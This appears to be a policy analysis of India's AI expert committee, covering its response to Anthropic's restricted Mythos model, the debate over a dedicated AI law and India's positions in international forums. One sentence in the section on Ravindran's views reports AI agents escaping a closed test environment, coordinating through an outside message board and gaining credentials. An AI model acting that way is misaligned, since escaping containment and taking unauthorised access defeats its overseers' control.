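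### The Claude Mythos case

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. It gave selected organisations, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first. MeitY set up the expert committee in the same month.

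By 17 April, the Indian payment firms One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked Anthropic for early access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). If attackers obtained a similar model first, they might find those weaknesses before the firms did.

The case raised the kind of questions that MeitY had created the committee to answer:

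- How much better was Mythos than models already on sale, and how soon would others catch up?
- Which Indian systems were most at risk?
- Could India test them properly without Mythos?
- Should India negotiate for access, ask Anthropic to run its models inside the country, or build its own?

Others dealt with these risks in public. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, took up the threat to banks. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* reported a meeting that included bank executives and senior officials of the Reserve Bank, CERT-In and NPCI, which runs India's main retail payment systems. The government also told CERT-In, the financial sector and the national centre for protecting critical information infrastructure to quickly secure power grids, telecom networks and banking channels, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is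 Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*.

MeitY handled the talks with Anthropic. On 28 April Krishnan told a conference in Chennai that the government was speaking to the company and called the danger a "very real threat", according to Ease My Prep's *Govt in Talks with Anthropic Over AI Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hindu. The next day, Kaur (2026) reported in *India Flags AI Safety Concerns in Talks With Anthropic Over ‘Mythos’ System* that officials had asked Anthropic to explain how the model worked and what safeguards it had. In May, Business Today (2026), citing the news site Moneycontrol, reported that Anthropic's India team had met online with officials from the finance ministry, MeitY and CERT-In.

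By then the government was also asking Anthropic to host its models in India. Officials argued that banks, telecom companies and critical infrastructure could not rely on AI systems running under a foreign jurisdiction, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Local hosting would help with jurisdiction and control over data, but it would not stop an attacker abroad from using another copy of the model or a different model. The committee would therefore have needed to treat hosting and attacks from abroad as separate issues in any briefing.

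Companies and CERT-In did the testing. Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported on 27 May that technology firms Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were among those checking their software, and that Infosys was preparing repairs to Finacle, its widely used banking software. CERT-In was testing government login systems and Aadhaar, the national identity programme. Mythos was restricted, so organisations used a weaker Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, according to Outlook Business.

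The Indian and US governments then took up the question of access. On 25 June Krishnan was in Washington, where India sought assurances that the United States would not suddenly cut off advanced models that Indian services relied on, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). The worry was reasonable, because American export curbs had already interrupted India's access to Claude Fable 5, a less restricted Anthropic model. Access to that model resumed only on 1 July. On 3 July India was still negotiating to join Project Glasswing, as IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported.

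Reports conflict on whether any Indian organisation received access to Mythos. MyInd's undated article *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* cites officials who said that unnamed Indian organisations were among 150 new recipients. But in July, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported that only the original participants in Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5, the newer version. The two accounts may concern different versions of the model, or the American restrictions may have blocked the access after it was offered. Either way, the ministry itself was still asking for access in July.

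None of these reports describes the committee as taking part in the response. Krishnan chairs it, but he spoke and negotiated as Secretary of MeitY. Vinayak Godse warned that attacks using such models could have a "catastrophic and cascading impact" on critical sectors, but he spoke as chief executive of the Data Security Council of India, which has a seat on the committee. Only Communications Today's *India weighs stricter regulatory framework for artificial intelligence*, a reprint from the newspaper Mint, connects the committee with Mythos. In it, unnamed officials said that the committee was considering a firmer approach to regulation, and one cited Mythos as a reason for concern. The officials also said that neither the committee nor the Group had a timetable for a first report.

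The committee may have advised in private. It was only weeks old, and nobody should expect six part-time advisers to organise the defence of a payment system, which is work for bodies with engineers and legal powers. The committee could have contributed more on less immediate questions, particularly how soon freely available models would match Mythos, because the answer determines how long India has to repair its systems.

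### Ravindran's view of frontier risk

The fullest account by a committee member of how he sees these risks is an interview with Ravindran, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), which the think tank Carnegie India published on 19 June 2026. Ravindran gave his personal views, and the committee did not come up. The name of the model they discussed is unclear in the machine-generated transcript, but the description fits Mythos.

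Ravindran said that people had not really expected such a model, although with hindsight they could have. He was more concerned that other systems, including open-weight models that anyone can download and run, seemed to have significant abilities of the same kind. A company or government can restrict access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that people have already made.

Even so, he did not regard the situation as catastrophic. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws, provided they move faster than attackers. He expected some disruption, followed by a "new equilibrium" in which automated security checks become a normal part of testing all software. This is plausible for a large software company that can update its products quickly, but it is less reassuring for an electricity distributor with old equipment, which may need a year to replace a faulty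 part even if the flaw is found within an hour.

Ravindran said that India has to depend on other countries' frontier models, the most capable ones, for this kind of testing. It is unclear whether Indian models could do the work, because their developers had concentrated on other uses. He thought India should quickly work out safe ways to use the available foreign models rather than wait for Indian ones. In the longer run, he wanted India to join the two countries that control the most capable models, if it could, and suggested using access to the Indian market as a bargaining tool. He admitted that he had no good answer and felt "a little lost" in the international politics of the question.

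He was much less interested in existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He thought it was the wrong place to begin for countries that could use AI to improve basic health care and education, and he named "existential risk" as one of the two most overused terms in AI safety. He considered people's emotional dependence on AI the neglected danger. He mentioned research suggesting that people who discuss a quarrel with a chatbot may become less willing to apologise, because the chatbot tells them they were right.

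Emotional dependence is a useful addition to the official list because it does not fit neatly into any of the six categories. His doubts about autonomy look less secure. He said AI was not ready to act independently and he was not sure it would be in his lifetime. Three months later, Business Standard reported that AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, coordinated through an outside message board and gained access to credentials linked to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This does not make them fit to take over a person's job, which was his point, but developers are already letting agents act with little supervision, so the Group needs advice about them now.

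### Closed models, company accounts and late news

A briefing system like this one can fail if the advisers cannot examine the most important models, rely on companies to describe their own products, or learn of a development too late. The evidence from India is strongest for the first problem.

Krishnan said in July that the ministry could test critical code with models about 60–70% as capable as Mythos, according to Gupta. He did not explain how he measured this, and a single percentage can leave out a lot. Testing with a weaker model is still worthwhile because it finds flaws that attackers with ordinary tools would also find, but it gives no assurance about flaws that only the stronger model can detect. A minister told that a payment system "passed" would need to know which model tested it.

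India also relies on companies' accounts, though the extent is harder to judge. Officials asked Anthropic about Mythos's safeguards because they could not examine the model themselves. The committee could compare the company's answers with evaluations that foreign institutes and independent researchers publish, but those would rarely cover Indian languages or infrastructure. India's relationship with Anthropic is also becoming closer. In December 2026 the company announced plans for an Indian laboratory whose first projects could include government portals, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026). Officials will probably learn more from working with the company's engineers, but they will also have a stake in the success of products whose risks they need to assess.

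Neither body has published dates or records of any briefings, so it is unknown whether information reached the Group late. The wider government responded to Mythos within weeks, which is respectable, but only after a company's public announcement and with no evident warning of its own.

Part of the difficulty may be how the ministry thinks about India's position. In September, Business Standard reported that ministry sources saw no reason for India to pause AI research because it was "not at the frontier end". That is a fair argument about research, but it is no reason to pay less attention to frontier models, since Indian banks needed to prepare for Mythos even though no Indian company had built anything like it.

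## Finding gaps in the law and advising on regulation

After the committee identifies a risk, its next job is to work out whether Indian law already covers it. When MeitY created the committee, the official view was that existing law mostly did. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* had concluded in November 2025 that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". Less than a year later, the minister said the risks now warranted one. The committee exists to advise on questions like this, but only one of the main press reports on the change, from April 2026, describes it as actively involved.

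### Why the drafters relied on existing law

The drafters' main reason was that many AI harms are existing offences committed with new tools. Using a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings, for instance, is still cheating by impersonation. In an annexe, they matched seven harms to statutes. For example, they listed misleading advertisements for AI services under the Consumer Protection Act, and training AI on personal data without consent under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act.

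They thought India should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The same kind of model can score loan applicants or spot crop disease, and the Reserve Bank understands lending better than a general AI regulator would. They also considered India's AI industry too young for licences and mandatory approvals, and advised regulators to avoid both unless necessary. Companies would begin with voluntary measures, regulators would learn which ones worked, and some could become compulsory later.

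The drafters left open the possibility of new legislation. They tied their view to "the current assessment of risks" and called for an urgent, comprehensive review of the law. Their action plan put the review and proposals for amendments in the short term, the amendments themselves in the medium term, and new laws for emerging risks in the long term. This order matters because a government that drafts a law before looking for gaps can easily duplicate existing duties and miss new harms.

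The annexe shows that some statute applies to each harm, but a victim may still be unable to use it. For hiring tools that discriminate, the annexe lists four acts, which deal with disability, transgender people, wages, and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (historically disadvantaged communities). None of them clearly covers a job applicant whom a tool marks down for her religion or regional accent. The list is meant to be illustrative, so other law may help her, but someone has to check whether it does.

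### The gaps the committee inherited

The largest gap the drafters identified was in the Information Technology Act of 2000, India's main internet law. The act gives "intermediaries" immunity for other people's unlawful content, provided they do not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it or modify it. The definition of an intermediary is broad, covering telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes, but a chatbot fits poorly because it composes its own answers. The drafters thought the immunity would not protect many systems that generate or modify content, and they recommended amending the act to settle how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable for them.

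In the summer of 2026, the MP Manish Tewari asked in Parliament whether chatbots counted as intermediaries, which was still an open question. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied that it depended on the service, what the AI system did and the applicable provisions, as Nadkarni reported in August. His answer probably describes the law accurately, but a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot in India could not tell from it who would be liable if the chatbot libelled someone.

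A narrower gap concerns the law against prenatal sex selection. India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus for this purpose, and the drafters worried that people could use AI models that analyse radiology images to get round the ban. The law's aim is clear enough, so a review would mainly have to establish whether duties written with clinics and scanning machines in mind also apply to software makers.

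Court rulings can change where the law has gaps while officials are still studying them. The drafters believed that the "fair dealing" exceptions in copyright law might not cover much modern AI training. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused interim relief to the news agency ANI in its case against OpenAI. According to Nadkarni, the court found at that preliminary stage that fair dealing did cover OpenAI's storage of ANI's works for training. A government department responsible for industry had already appointed a committee on AI and copyright in April 2025. The TPEC would add little by starting a third inquiry, and could do more on questions that no other body has taken up, such as the sex-selection law.

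### A worked example: deepfakes

Suppose a fraudster uses an AI tool to make a convincing video of a well-known banker recommending a fake investment, and posts it on a social network. A gap analysis would begin by distinguishing among the people and companies involved, because the law treats them differently.

| Who | What existing law provides | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster | Offences such as cheating by impersonation, forgery and defamation | Whether the police can find him, especially if he is abroad |
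| The company whose AI tool made the video | The duties of an intermediary, if it is one | Whether it is one, and what it owes the victims if it is not |
| The social network | Duties to label synthetic content and to remove it when a court or competent authority flags it | Whether it can detect unlabelled fakes |
| The banker and the investors | Complaints to the platform, the police or a court | How fast they can get help, and who pays for the losses |

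The next step is to sort the doubts by cause, since a law may be missing, unclear or badly enforced. The fraudster has plainly committed an offence, so a new crime of making deepfakes would do little to catch him, and better-trained cybercrime police would do more. How the law applies to the AI company is unclear, which an amendment could fix. For the platforms, the law was closest to missing until 2026, because the IT rules did not formally define synthetic content.

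The analyst then chooses the lightest instrument that would close the gap. The lightest is guidance on how existing law applies. A ministry can also make rules under an existing act, and beyond that Parliament can amend the act or pass a new one. For platforms, the government chose to amend the IT rules of 2021, and the new duties took effect on 20 February 2026.

The amendments cover audio and video created or altered with AI that appear authentic, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). They exclude routine editing, accessibility improvements, and good-faith educational or design work. Platforms must label synthetic content and take it down within three hours when a court or competent authority flags it. The government has also proposed that labels stay visible throughout a video.

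The last step is to check whether the remedy works. Labels work best with people who do not intend to deceive. A fraudster will omit or remove the label, and the Guidelines acknowledge that malicious actors could get round watermarks and similar tools. The three-hour deadline is stricter, but it starts only after a court or authority has acted.

On 5 August 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to impropriety over an ethanol programme. According to Nadkarni, the court also asked why platforms had no effective way of dealing with clearly abusive material without making victims go to court. A cabinet minister needed a court order, so an ordinary person would probably need one too. The short deadline also gives platforms little time to notice when a flagged clip is lawful satire. A useful review would measure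 how long victims wait for an order and how much lawful material platforms remove.

The committee cannot have helped write the February rules, which were in force nearly two months before it was formed. The drafters had wanted the Group, with the committee's support, to review the law on authenticating content and recommend measures against deepfakes to MeitY and other agencies. The review would still be worth doing as a test of the new rules, but there is no public sign that it has begun.

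### The April report of stricter guidelines

In April 2026, the business newspaper Mint reported that the committee was preparing guidelines that could end India's light-touch approach of governing AI through existing laws and voluntary measures.

The report relied on two unnamed senior officials. The first said that the approach the committee was considering for various sectors "could be different" from the light-touch Guidelines, and that the government had never promised to keep its position unchanged. The second attributed the demand for tighter oversight to two controversies over explicit images from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and to the release of Claude Mythos. The second official also said the government would keep all options open, including an eventual AI law across sectors.

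Mint's report is decent evidence that officials were rethinking the policy, and later events support this. It is weaker evidence that the committee was writing anything, because the officials' quoted words describe an approach under consideration, and the phrase about preparing guidelines is Mint's own. Neither official said what the guidelines would contain, and the ministry did not answer Mint's questions. Mint had seen both founding orders and listed the members correctly, but it misdated the Guidelines to 15 November and wrongly attributed them to the Principal Scientific Adviser's committee. Its wording on who was drafting what may be equally imprecise.

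The founding order neither confirms the story nor rules it out. MeitY did not list drafting rules among the committee's tasks, and its companion order makes the Group responsible for issuing guidelines. The law firm Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026) divides the work in the same way. However, the committee must also help the Group perform its functions, so it could prepare a text for the Group to issue. The government broadcaster News On AIR included "regulatory measures" among the subjects the committee would advise on. The officials most likely meant that the committee would recommend firmer rules for some sectors and leave the decision to the Group.

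The same month, Business Standard reported on a unified legal framework and named the Group as the body responsible for it. According to the summary in Vision IAS's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* (2026), the framework would cover every company offering AI tools in India, including makers of language models and chatbots. It would also set up regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision and with some legal protection. The summary mentions the committee only as a source of expertise. Both April reports describe the government as considering firmer rules, but they differ on which body would write them.

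### From "not needed" to a late consultation paper

Pressure for a law began before either body existed. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that on 19 December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, that India did not need a single law across sectors at that stage. A parliamentary committee with members from both houses was then finishing an inquiry. It took evidence from ministries at five sittings between January 2025 and January 2026. On 30 March 2026 it presented its report, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

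Singh (2026) reported in *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law* that the MPs recommended that the government examine whether such a law was feasible. MeitY maintained that existing law was sufficient, citing the data protection rules of 2025 and the three-hour limit for removing deepfakes. MeitY's position was optimistic about data protection, as the data protection act's provisions on children were still moving towards implementation when Nadkarni wrote about them in August.

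By June the minister had begun to change his position. Vaishnaw told the news agency PTI that the IT Act long predated the rapid rise of AI, that India might need a new legal framework, and that discussions with industry were under way. S. Krishnan, the ministry's Secretary, went further at a cybersecurity event in Delhi on 3 July. He said existing law had been adequate for the first concerns about AI because the ministry had been able to make new rules under it, but he also said, "We may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

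Krishnan said that his ministry could prepare draft legislation, The Pioneer reported, but he could not say when a law would appear. On 9 July he said that the government would start discussions with different groups and begin drafting. In August, Nadkarni noted that the law's form, scope and relationship with existing acts were still unknown. Krishnan chairs the expert committee, so he could easily have drawn on its advice, but these reports do not credit the committee with any of the drafting.

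On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised to publish a consultation paper within a month and again said the ministry would write it. The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reported that the consultation paper would mainly cover safety, but also deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and skills.

The consultation paper was to be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). In such a framework, engineers build legal requirements into the technology. For example, a video generator might automatically label every clip, so that compliance does not depend on each user. Vaishnaw said that law alone could not regulate AI and that industry had to take primary responsibility for its risks.

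On 23 October he took a firmer position on legislation, telling a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. He was vaguer about the paper, which he now expected "in the coming weeks". EconoTimes noted that he did not explain why the government had changed its mind.

The month ended in early November without a paper. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that MeitY had attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, and placed it amid global concerns over AI and encryption, which keeps payments and messages secret. The explanation is believable, since officials would not want to publish questions that new models had already made outdated. But the models will keep changing, and a consultation paper could ask the public how the law should deal with that. Advising on new capabilities is also part of the committee's task, so the ministry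 could have asked it for help if uncertainty about those capabilities was delaying the paper. No one has reported whether it did.

### The case for a dedicated law

In June, Vaishnaw pointed to the age of the IT Act, which Parliament passed long before software could write a news report or imitate a voice. But in his answer to Tewari, Prasada told Parliament that the act is technology-neutral and applies to computer systems and intermediaries whatever technology they use. Where its definitions no longer fit, Parliament can amend them, as the Guidelines recommend. The light-touch side has the stronger argument here, because an outdated definition is mainly a reason to update that definition.

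A stronger argument concerns risks that no sectoral regulator can manage alone. The Reserve Bank can tell a bank how to use an AI model, but it does not supervise the foreign company that built the model, and an electricity company using the same model answers to a different regulator. One of the officials Mint cited pointed to this kind of risk in describing the danger of Mythos to finance and energy. Ashish Aggarwal, a vice-president at Nasscom, told Mint there was broad agreement that AI "cannot be approached only through a sectoral lens". He wanted a coherent approach across industries but did not call for a law.

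An Indian statute could require developers who sell in India to report serious incidents and hand over test results, although it would not stop an attacker abroad or recall a model that anyone can download. When officials wanted to know about Mythos's safeguards, they had to ask Anthropic. A legal duty to answer such questions would be worth having.

Nadkarni suggested instead that a central law might bring some structure to the growing collection of principles, institutions, sectoral requirements and court decisions. A company may now have to read the Guidelines, the IT rules, its own regulator's circulars and several judgments to learn its duties. The drafters proposed a simpler remedy, a master circular listing the applicable regulations and good practice. This would help companies find the law, but it could not settle unclear points of law, such as the status of chatbots.

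### The case for the light touch

Until the spring of 2026, the government was the main defender of light-touch regulation, arguing that existing laws were enough. Krishnan's July remarks are the most significant response because he ran the ministry that had made this argument. He said the laws had been adequate for the initial problems but might not be for newer ones. He did not disown the earlier argument, and his remarks fit the drafters' condition that their view depended on the current assessment of risks.

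Cost is a more durable argument. The drafters feared that heavy compliance duties would burden an industry at an early stage, and a compliance department is much harder to afford for a start-up with five engineers than for Google. But a law can impose duties in proportion to size and risk. The drafters themselves favoured graded liability, under which a company's responsibility depends on what it does, how much risk it could foresee and how careful it was. Unclear law is also expensive for small firms, which have to pay lawyers to work out what it requires.

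Supporters of light-touch regulation also argue that technology moves faster than Parliament. MeitY struggled to finish even a consultation paper before the models changed, which seems to support them. The usual answer is to put lasting duties in an act and leave the details to rules, which a ministry can revise quickly. India already does this under the IT Act, as with the February amendments on synthetic content. But this gives officials wide discretion with less scrutiny from Parliament.

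Vaishnaw supports a law but also believes that industry must take the primary responsibility. Companies know their own systems best, but voluntary measures need someone outside the companies to check them. A government needs good testers even more if it lacks legal powers to demand information. India has budgeted little for such checks. According to figures that MeitY gave the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, the IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), of which 20.46 crore, or about 0.2%, is for safe and trusted AI.

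Some problems would remain under either policy. According to Kumar, Krishnan said in July that India has a system for registering virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, but that many providers serve Indian customers from abroad without registering. India would have the same difficulty enforcing a new AI law against a foreign developer with no office or staff in the country.

The choice is also less stark than the two labels suggest, because dedicated AI laws differ widely between countries. The drafters' survey of other countries describes strict requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union and moderate fines in South Korea. Japan's law of May 2025 created a strategy centre and relies on non-binding guidelines. A law like Japan's would leave most of India's present approach in place, while one like the EU's would replace much of it. Vaishnaw's emphasis on technical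 solutions and industry's responsibility suggests a lighter law, but by early December he had not published any proposed duties.

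## Advising on India's positions in international forums

Two of the committee's six tasks are to track developments in AI policy and governance abroad and to advise on India's diplomatic engagements on AI governance. For example, if several governments began requiring developers to report serious incidents, the committee would find out how the rules worked and whether companies obeyed them. It could then advise the Group on whether India should press for the same requirement in international talks.

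MeitY's founding order does not name any forums. The state broadcaster News On AIR reported only that the advice would cover India's engagements "across international forums". The news site Tech Observer listed the G20, the Global Partnership on AI and bilateral technology dialogues. These are sensible examples, but the order does not limit the committee to them.

### Who speaks for India

MeitY made the Group responsible for developing and overseeing India's position on AI governance. The Ministry of External Affairs (MEA), which sits on neither body, does much of the negotiating. In its published FAQs, the MEA says its role is to coordinate international engagements, negotiate technology partnerships and protect India's strategic interests in multilateral technology governance.

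The Ministry of External Affairs (MEA) already has a unit for this work, the New, Emerging and Strategic Technologies (NEST) Division. MEA's *Brief about the NEST Division* says the ministry set it up in 2020 to handle technology diplomacy and the foreign policy and legal sides of new technologies. MEA's *Brief Nest Division* adds that the division keeps the ministry up to date on AI and other fields and coordinates with organisations in India. That overlaps a good deal with the committee's tracking task. The diplomats should know more about what other governments want and what a treaty can oblige them to do, while the committee is better placed to judge whether a proposed test or safeguard would work.

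MeitY also conducts some diplomacy itself. Its junior minister, Jitin Prasada, led the Indian delegation to a G20 meeting in September 2026, according to India Education Diary's *Union Minister of State Jitin Prasada participates in the G20 Innovation Ministers’* (2026). S. Krishnan, the committee's chair, went to Washington in June for a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains. The Principal Scientific Adviser's office also convened a three-day technology forum in Bengaluru with the MEA and other partners, as Prokerala's *India advances global tech diplomacy, cooperation through Technology Dialogue 2026* (2026) reported in December.

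The committee's influence probably depends on which ministry leads. At a meeting like the one in Washington, its chair can use the advice himself. For talks at the United Nations, the advice has to go to the Group and then to a ministry that did not take part in the committee's discussions. MeitY could solve much of this problem by sending the committee's papers to the NEST Division, which the order does not prevent.

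### The main forums

India has to take positions on AI in at least five places, and its standing differs in each.

- **The AI summit series.** These meetings of governments and companies began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries signed its declaration at first, and the number of supporters later rose to 91, including the United States, China and Russia, according to Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026). As the latest host, India has an interest in seeing later summits build on that text.
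- **The United Nations.** The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, covered AI's social and economic effects, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights, according to Prokerala's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead Indian delegation at UN Global Dialogue* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that the Dialogue was not meant to produce a treaty.
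- **The Global Partnership on AI.** India was a founding member in 2020. The partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024, which gives India a place in those discussions although it does not belong to the OECD. The place has practical value because the Guidelines borrow the OECD's definition of an AI incident, and India would want a say if the definition changed.
- **The G20.** India is a full member and held the presidency in 2023. The group works by consensus among governments with very different AI industries, so its texts on AI tend to be general.
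- **The international network of AI safety institutes.** Government testing bodies use the network to compare methods. India was not among its ten founding members in November 2024. The Guidelines give the lead here to the AI Safety Institute, whose limited capacity restricts what India can bring, so the committee's role is secondary.

India's membership in both BRICS and Pax Silica complicates its position. At the BRICS summit that India hosted in September 2026, China's president Xi Jinping proposed cooperation on open-source AI (MK, 2026, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*). In February India joined Pax Silica, which India Gazette's *AI will be one of the defining engines of prosperity* described as a pact for economic and military security, and as part of an effort by Washington and its allies to rely less on Beijing. In November India, the United States and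 eight other countries signed a declaration that treats protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*).

India can belong to both BRICS and Pax Silica, and it has long avoided choosing sides. On 4 December the head of the NEST Division, Sadre Alam, said India was trying to balance technological self-reliance with trusted supply partnerships with friendly countries, according to Webindia123's *Technology must be a bridge, not a barrier* (2026). But specific commitments could conflict. For instance, a plan to build Indian services on Chinese open models might suit a BRICS project but worry the Pax Silica partners. The committee could warn the Group about such conflicts before a minister signs anything. MAIT's seat is useful here because its members buy and build the hardware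 that Pax Silica focuses on.

None of the three named members is known for a career in diplomacy, and even Ravindran, who has the most international experience of AI governance, has admitted to feeling lost in its politics. The committee's advice should therefore be most reliable on technical questions, such as what a proposed test measures, and less reliable on how the US or Chinese government will react.

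### The United Nations panel and Ravindran's seat

Ravindran has a seat on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly established the panel through a resolution of 26 August 2025, according to IIT Madras (2026). The panel assesses the evidence on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and submits its reports to the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss how to respond.

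Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*, before UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The General Assembly then appointed them for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, appeared with Guterres at the launch of the preliminary report on 1 July (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)).

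According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the panel warned that AI might cause catastrophic damage, whether or not anyone used it maliciously, and that the technology was outpacing science and governments. The panel plans a fuller report for 2027.

Ravindran is the only Indian on the panel, according to Ease My Prep's *An expert member of the world's first global scientific body on AI* (2026), a summary of an Indian Express interview. IIT Madras announced his appointment to the panel about seven weeks before MeitY put him on the committee, so the ministry presumably knew and may have seen it as an advantage.

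Ravindran can tell a minister whether a panel statement about catastrophic harm rests on experiments, incidents or expert judgement, which the statement alone does not show. He can also say where the panel's members disagreed, if its rules allow it. He would need to keep the panel's findings apart from his own opinions, since he considers "existential risk" an overused term. Because he works in India, he can also bring the panel studies of problems that researchers abroad may not have noticed, such as any tendency of models to fail more often in Indian languages or to treat people differently by caste.

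His roles on the two bodies are in tension. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that panel members serve "in their personal capacity", and Careers360's *IIT Madras professor among 40 experts nominated by UN chief* describes them as independent of governments and institutions. The committee, by contrast, exists to help one government, including in deciding what to say in negotiations.

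If the panel drafted a finding that voluntary commitments by AI companies have had little measurable effect, Ravindran would have a reason to want softer wording, because he led the drafting of Guidelines that rely on such commitments. The Indian government would also have a reason to want to see the draft early. If the finding then went to the Global Dialogue, he could be advising India on how to respond to a report he had helped write. Even if he did nothing wrong, another government that disliked a finding could cite his position in Delhi to question it.

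The conflict looks manageable. One member of 40 cannot easily steer the report, and the committee has no power to decide India's position. The panel would also lose many people who understand policy if it excluded all government advisers. Ravindran could keep unpublished panel material away from the committee and stay out of any panel discussion of Indian policy. The committee could note his role whenever it advises on the panel's work. Nothing suggests that he has mixed the two roles improperly.

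### A live question: the call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

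The call had political support. At the General Assembly's high-level week this year, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The leaders of Finland and Norway had issued their own call for control of frontier models, and Finland's minister said the summit had heeded it (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*).

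India does not appear to have replied publicly by early December. The closest thing to an official position is a speech by Kirti Vardhan Singh, the minister of state for external affairs, in Geneva on 7 July. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he said that the United Nations was the right place for the Dialogue and that governance should preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse. He also said developing countries had to close their "glaring capacity gaps" before they could participate meaningfully.

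Much of this fits the Bridgetown proposals. The likely disagreement is over order and timing. If India insists on building capacity first, it will consider a one-year deadline for oversight too short. If it accepts the deadline, it will want firm promises of help in return.

A useful briefing would take the proposals one at a time, because India's interests differ from one to the next.

| Proposal | What India could gain | What the committee would need to find out |
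|---|---|---|
| Common tests for powerful models | Evidence about foreign models that Indian officials cannot examine | Who would run the tests, and whether they would cover Indian languages and infrastructure |
| Shared reports of serious incidents and near misses | Earlier warning of failures abroad | Whether India could supply comparable reports, given that its own AI incident database is probably not running |
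| Independent oversight | Some influence over companies outside Indian jurisdiction | Whether inspectors could also examine Indian developers and government systems |
| Human control of frontier models | Protection against accidents that India cannot prevent | What "control" would require of developers, and whether it would restrict future Indian models |
| Regional pools of processors | Cheaper computing for researchers and start-ups | Who would pay, and whether US export controls would allow it |

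The briefing would also need a calendar. The Dialogue's second session is due in New York in May 2027, about halfway through Guterres's year, so the Group would need a position by early spring to influence a text. The briefing should also compare each option with what India has already accepted in the New Delhi declaration, the BRICS declaration and Pax Silica.

MK argued in September that India should call for a temporary, verifiable pause in frontier development, which goes further than anything on Guterres's list of starting points. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and agreed capability thresholds would trigger more testing or a halt. MK thought the BRICS declaration had missed the chance to propose restraint, although it acknowledged AI's risks. MeitY sources had seen no reason for India to slow its own work, but India could hold that view and still support limits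 on the few companies at the frontier. MK recognised a harder objection, that a pause could preserve the lead of American and Chinese companies. The committee could help by explaining which thresholds evaluators can measure, because a pause that nobody can verify would mostly restrain the companies that honestly comply.

On the present evidence, India has good reason to support common tests and incident reports early. They would give it the kind of information it had to request from Anthropic during the Mythos episode, and they would place little burden on it because few Indian companies build frontier models. It could reasonably wait for a text before committing to an oversight body.

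### The missing written strategy

A briefing of this kind is easier to write when the government has put its aims on paper. In October 2026, Parliament's Committee on External Affairs said it was surprised that India had no single written strategy linking technology with its foreign policy. It asked the MEA to prepare a public "technology vision and strategy document" and proposed a new coordination body, according to Hindustan Times' *Parl panel seeks public tech strategy, new coordination body* (2026). An earlier version of the article, *Parliamentary panel asks for a public tech strategy* (2026), said the MPs had reportedly recommended a separate technology diplomacy strategy for the ministry.

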